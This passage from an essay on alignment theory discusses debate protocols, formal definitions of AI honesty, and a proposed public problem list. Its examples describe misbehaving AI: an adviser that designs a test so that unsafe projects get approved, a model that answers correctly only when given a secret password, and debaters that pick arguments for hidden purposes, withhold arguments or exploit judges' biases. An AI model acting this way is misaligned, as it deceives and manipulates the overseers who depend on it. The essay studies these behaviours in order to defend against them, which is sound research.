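A second result, from *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), concerns how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose a circuit with about a million (2²⁰) logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify the gate and the three bits Alice gave for its output and two inputs, for a total of 23.

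For a question that depends on all n bits of its input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. Proving that the judge must read log₂ n + 6 bits for some problem with easily checkable solutions would also prove that the problem needs circuits with at least 8n gates. The best known circuit lower bound for any specific problem of this kind is about 5n, and improving it would be a breakthrough. Someone who picked "can we raise the lower bound?" from a list might not realize this, so a curator should add a warning. The theorem also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find a wrong gate, which assumes away the obfuscation problem.

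The agenda shouldn't be credited with these theorems. Jonah Brown-Cohen is an author of the 2025 paper and of both papers that prove them, and Irving is an author of two of the three, so they might well have worked on the questions anyway. The sequence does show that work on one such question can lead to an answer to another within about a year, which is what a problem list is meant to encourage among strangers.

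### What a model knows

The completeness theorem requires that Alice "know" the answer to every smaller claim, which formally means that some single strategy in a given class answers all of them correctly. If the class consists of all neural networks of a certain size, this condition holds as long as one such network would answer correctly, even if training produces a different one.

UK AISI would like to replace correctness with honesty as the goal of debate, so that a model gives its best guess when nobody can be certain. Its first attempt at a definition counts the debater Alice as honest if no small circuit that can consult her distinguishes her correct runs from her incorrect ones much better than chance. If such a circuit existed, some part of Alice would have known when she was wrong.

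We can test the definition on three imaginary versions of Alice. The first knows every answer and always gives the wrong one, the second knows every answer and gives it, and the third knows nothing and guesses. Only the first should count as dishonest. But she is never correct, so a circuit that always outputs "incorrect" is right every time. If "chance" means the accuracy of the best fixed guess, no circuit can beat chance, and the definition counts her as honest.

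One could instead show the circuit a correct and an incorrect run on the same question. The liar then fails, but so does the truthful Alice, because a circuit that consults her can easily tell the two runs apart. A third version, which seems to work better, counts Alice as honest if no small circuit that consults her answers questions noticeably more accurately than she does.

| Definition | Liar | Truthful Alice | Guesser |
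|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can sort her correct runs from her incorrect ones | Honest (wrong) | Honest | Honest |
| Nobody can tell a correct run from an incorrect one on the same question | Dishonest | Dishonest (wrong) | Honest |
| Nobody can use her to get more accurate answers than hers | Dishonest | Honest | Honest |

The liar fails the third test because a circuit can reverse her answers. The definition also rightly counts Alice as dishonest if she answers correctly only when a question contains a secret password, because a circuit with the password built in outperforms her. But nobody without the password could find that circuit, and she would look like an honest guesser, so the definition may be right but impossible to apply.

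### What counts as manipulation

Alice may still mislead even if what she says is accurate. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow have a model in which manipulation doesn't have to fit the obvious definition, which is getting someone to believe something false by saying something false. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* suggests using this model to study misaligned AI systems.

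Suppose 30% of proposed projects are safe, and a manager approves a project if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without further information she approves none. An AI adviser whose objective is to get projects approved designs a test that every safe project passes and that three in seven unsafe ones also pass. Half of the projects that pass are safe, so the manager approves every project that passes, which is 60% of all proposals. She knows how the test works, the adviser reports every result truthfully, and her beliefs are accurate, but half the projects she approves are unsafe.

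Some people would call this manipulation because the adviser chose the test to get its way, while others would say that a fully informed manager made her own decision. A proof assistant can verify the arithmetic under either view. The model also assumes that the manager reasons perfectly, and UK AISI asks how much changes if she doesn't.

The same difficulty arises in debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many arguments can lead to the same correct verdict, so a debater can choose the ones that also serve some other purpose. A definition that looks only at the verdict, or only at whether each statement is accurate, would not cover that choice.

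### Whether the assumptions hold for a trained network

A theorem about equilibrium gives a guarantee only for systems trained to that equilibrium. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* calls for ways to detect whether training has reached it. The theorems on prover-estimator debate also cover only a fraction 1 − ε of cases. An error rate of 1% over a million decisions means 10,000 errors, and a single one might be catastrophic.

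Brown-Cohen and his co-authors suggest using Alice's average reward to measure how well training has worked. In the example with three reports, an honest Alice can count on a reward of at most 4/9. If she averages 0.42 and η is 0.02, the soundness bound implies that she answers at least 90% of questions correctly. This holds only if Bob plays well against her, since she could also earn a high reward because Bob is badly trained. Using the measure therefore requires checking that Bob plays well.

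Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that most earlier theory of debate leaves out learning. It assumes the debaters know how the judge decides, whereas a trained system has to infer this from verdicts. They found tasks that competing debaters can never learn but that cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

They also studied a judge who is sometimes wrong. For any number d above 1, there are tasks that debaters can learn with d mistakes if the judge is reliable, but on which every learner makes at least a fixed fraction of d × k mistakes if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. For d = 10 and k = 20, that is on the order of 200 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labeled examples, the number of mistakes need not grow much faster than the number of wrong labels.

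Experiments are needed to determine whether human judges err often enough for this to matter and whether competing debaters get stuck in practice.

### Are definitions the bottleneck?

The Manifund applicant thinks the field lacks definitions more than proofs because it is mostly in a "pre-formalization stage", where the difficulty is turning philosophical questions into mathematical ones. UK AISI hopes for concepts that would do for AI security what entropy did for information theory. In its agenda, it asks what "independent" and "more capable" should mean, and which notion of equilibrium suits AI systems that can make binding commitments.

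If this is right, easily produced proofs may even do harm. An AI prover can prove a hundred theorems about a bad definition in a day, each checked by the kernel, and readers may take those checks as evidence about alignment. They might have done so with the Lean definition of "aligned" that an AI system with the opposite of human preferences could satisfy.

People usually discover that a definition is bad when they find a consequence they don't want. Provers make these consequences easier to find, by proving an absurd theorem or failing to prove an obvious one. If someone had stated UK AISI's first definition of honesty and the three test cases in Lean, a prover might have rejected the definition in minutes.

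The history of stability is a good test of both views. The first version of the 2025 paper, from June, used a different definition, which considered only errors that stay below ε for each smaller claim whatever the answers to the earlier claims were. In the example of the three correct reports, with ε = 10%, this restriction limits the chance that at least two reports come out wrong to 2.8%, so the errors seem to shrink. But a strategic Bob isn't bound by the restriction. He can say that reports go wrong in pairs, and then the majority is wrong in 15% of draws, although each report still has only a 10% chance of being wrong.

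This example doesn't by itself refute the original theorem, but it shows a kind of error that the first definition didn't protect against. In a footnote to the revision, the researchers report that the main theorem failed with the first definition and that they replaced that definition, but they don't give a counterexample.

Supporters of the reply can point out that the fault in the definition was found because a proof depended on it. The acknowledgments thank Lean for rejecting the proof at stages when Irving did not yet fully understand it. But they don't say whether Lean exposed this fault, so it is unclear how much credit formalization deserves.

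Supporters of the first view can point to where the new definition came from. UK AISI had already doubted the old one, noting that its form was a by-product of the proof technique, and had asked for something better. The replacement equals fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists had studied for other reasons, and finding it required someone who knew that literature. Li and colleagues then proved that this quantity determines the resources any protocol of this type needs, which is much better evidence for a definition than a proof that works when using it.

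The two views are therefore partly compatible. Provers can shorten the time before a bad definition fails, in this case about a year. On this evidence, they are less useful for suggesting a replacement. They also help only when a definition has consequences that people can agree are wrong. Everybody agrees that the liar is dishonest, but they do not agree about the adviser's test.

### Who would keep the list

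Someone has to judge whether a formal statement expresses the intended question, decide which versions to include, and notice when a new theorem has made an entry obsolete. Bloom does this for the Erdős problems, and a large community of number theorists can correct him. Few people have the same overview of alignment theory. Brown-Cohen co-wrote three of the five debate papers discussed here, and the other two come from groups based mainly in Canada and at Australia's national science agency. If the same few people write the definitions, prove the theorems and approve the statements, they are likely to share blind spots.

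It would help to split the work on a definition between experts and outsiders. An expert would only have to confirm, in a sentence or two, what the definition is for and which test cases it must get right. Outsiders, including people who use AI provers, could then look for counterexamples, which are easy to check. This would save the experts' time for the part that nobody else can do.

A public list could also draw work towards the problems that are easiest to state. The 2026 theorems concern the numbers of queries, circuit gates and mistakes, which complexity theory and learning theory had already defined. UK AISI's agenda also covers systematic human error and debaters that withhold their best arguments to avoid being trained on them. These problems need a model of people or of training before anyone can prove much. Lechner and colleagues come closest to addressing systematic human error,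 but they allow wrong verdicts of any kind, whereas UK AISI worries about biases that many judges share and that an AI system could learn to exploit. A running count of solved problems would reward people for avoiding such questions.

One remedy is to give undefined concepts entries too. The entry for honesty would list each attempted definition, the purpose it was meant to serve, and the case that broke it, much like the table of three Alices above. Contributors could make progress by adding a definition or by finding a case that breaks one, and newcomers would not have to rediscover known counterexamples such as the liar.
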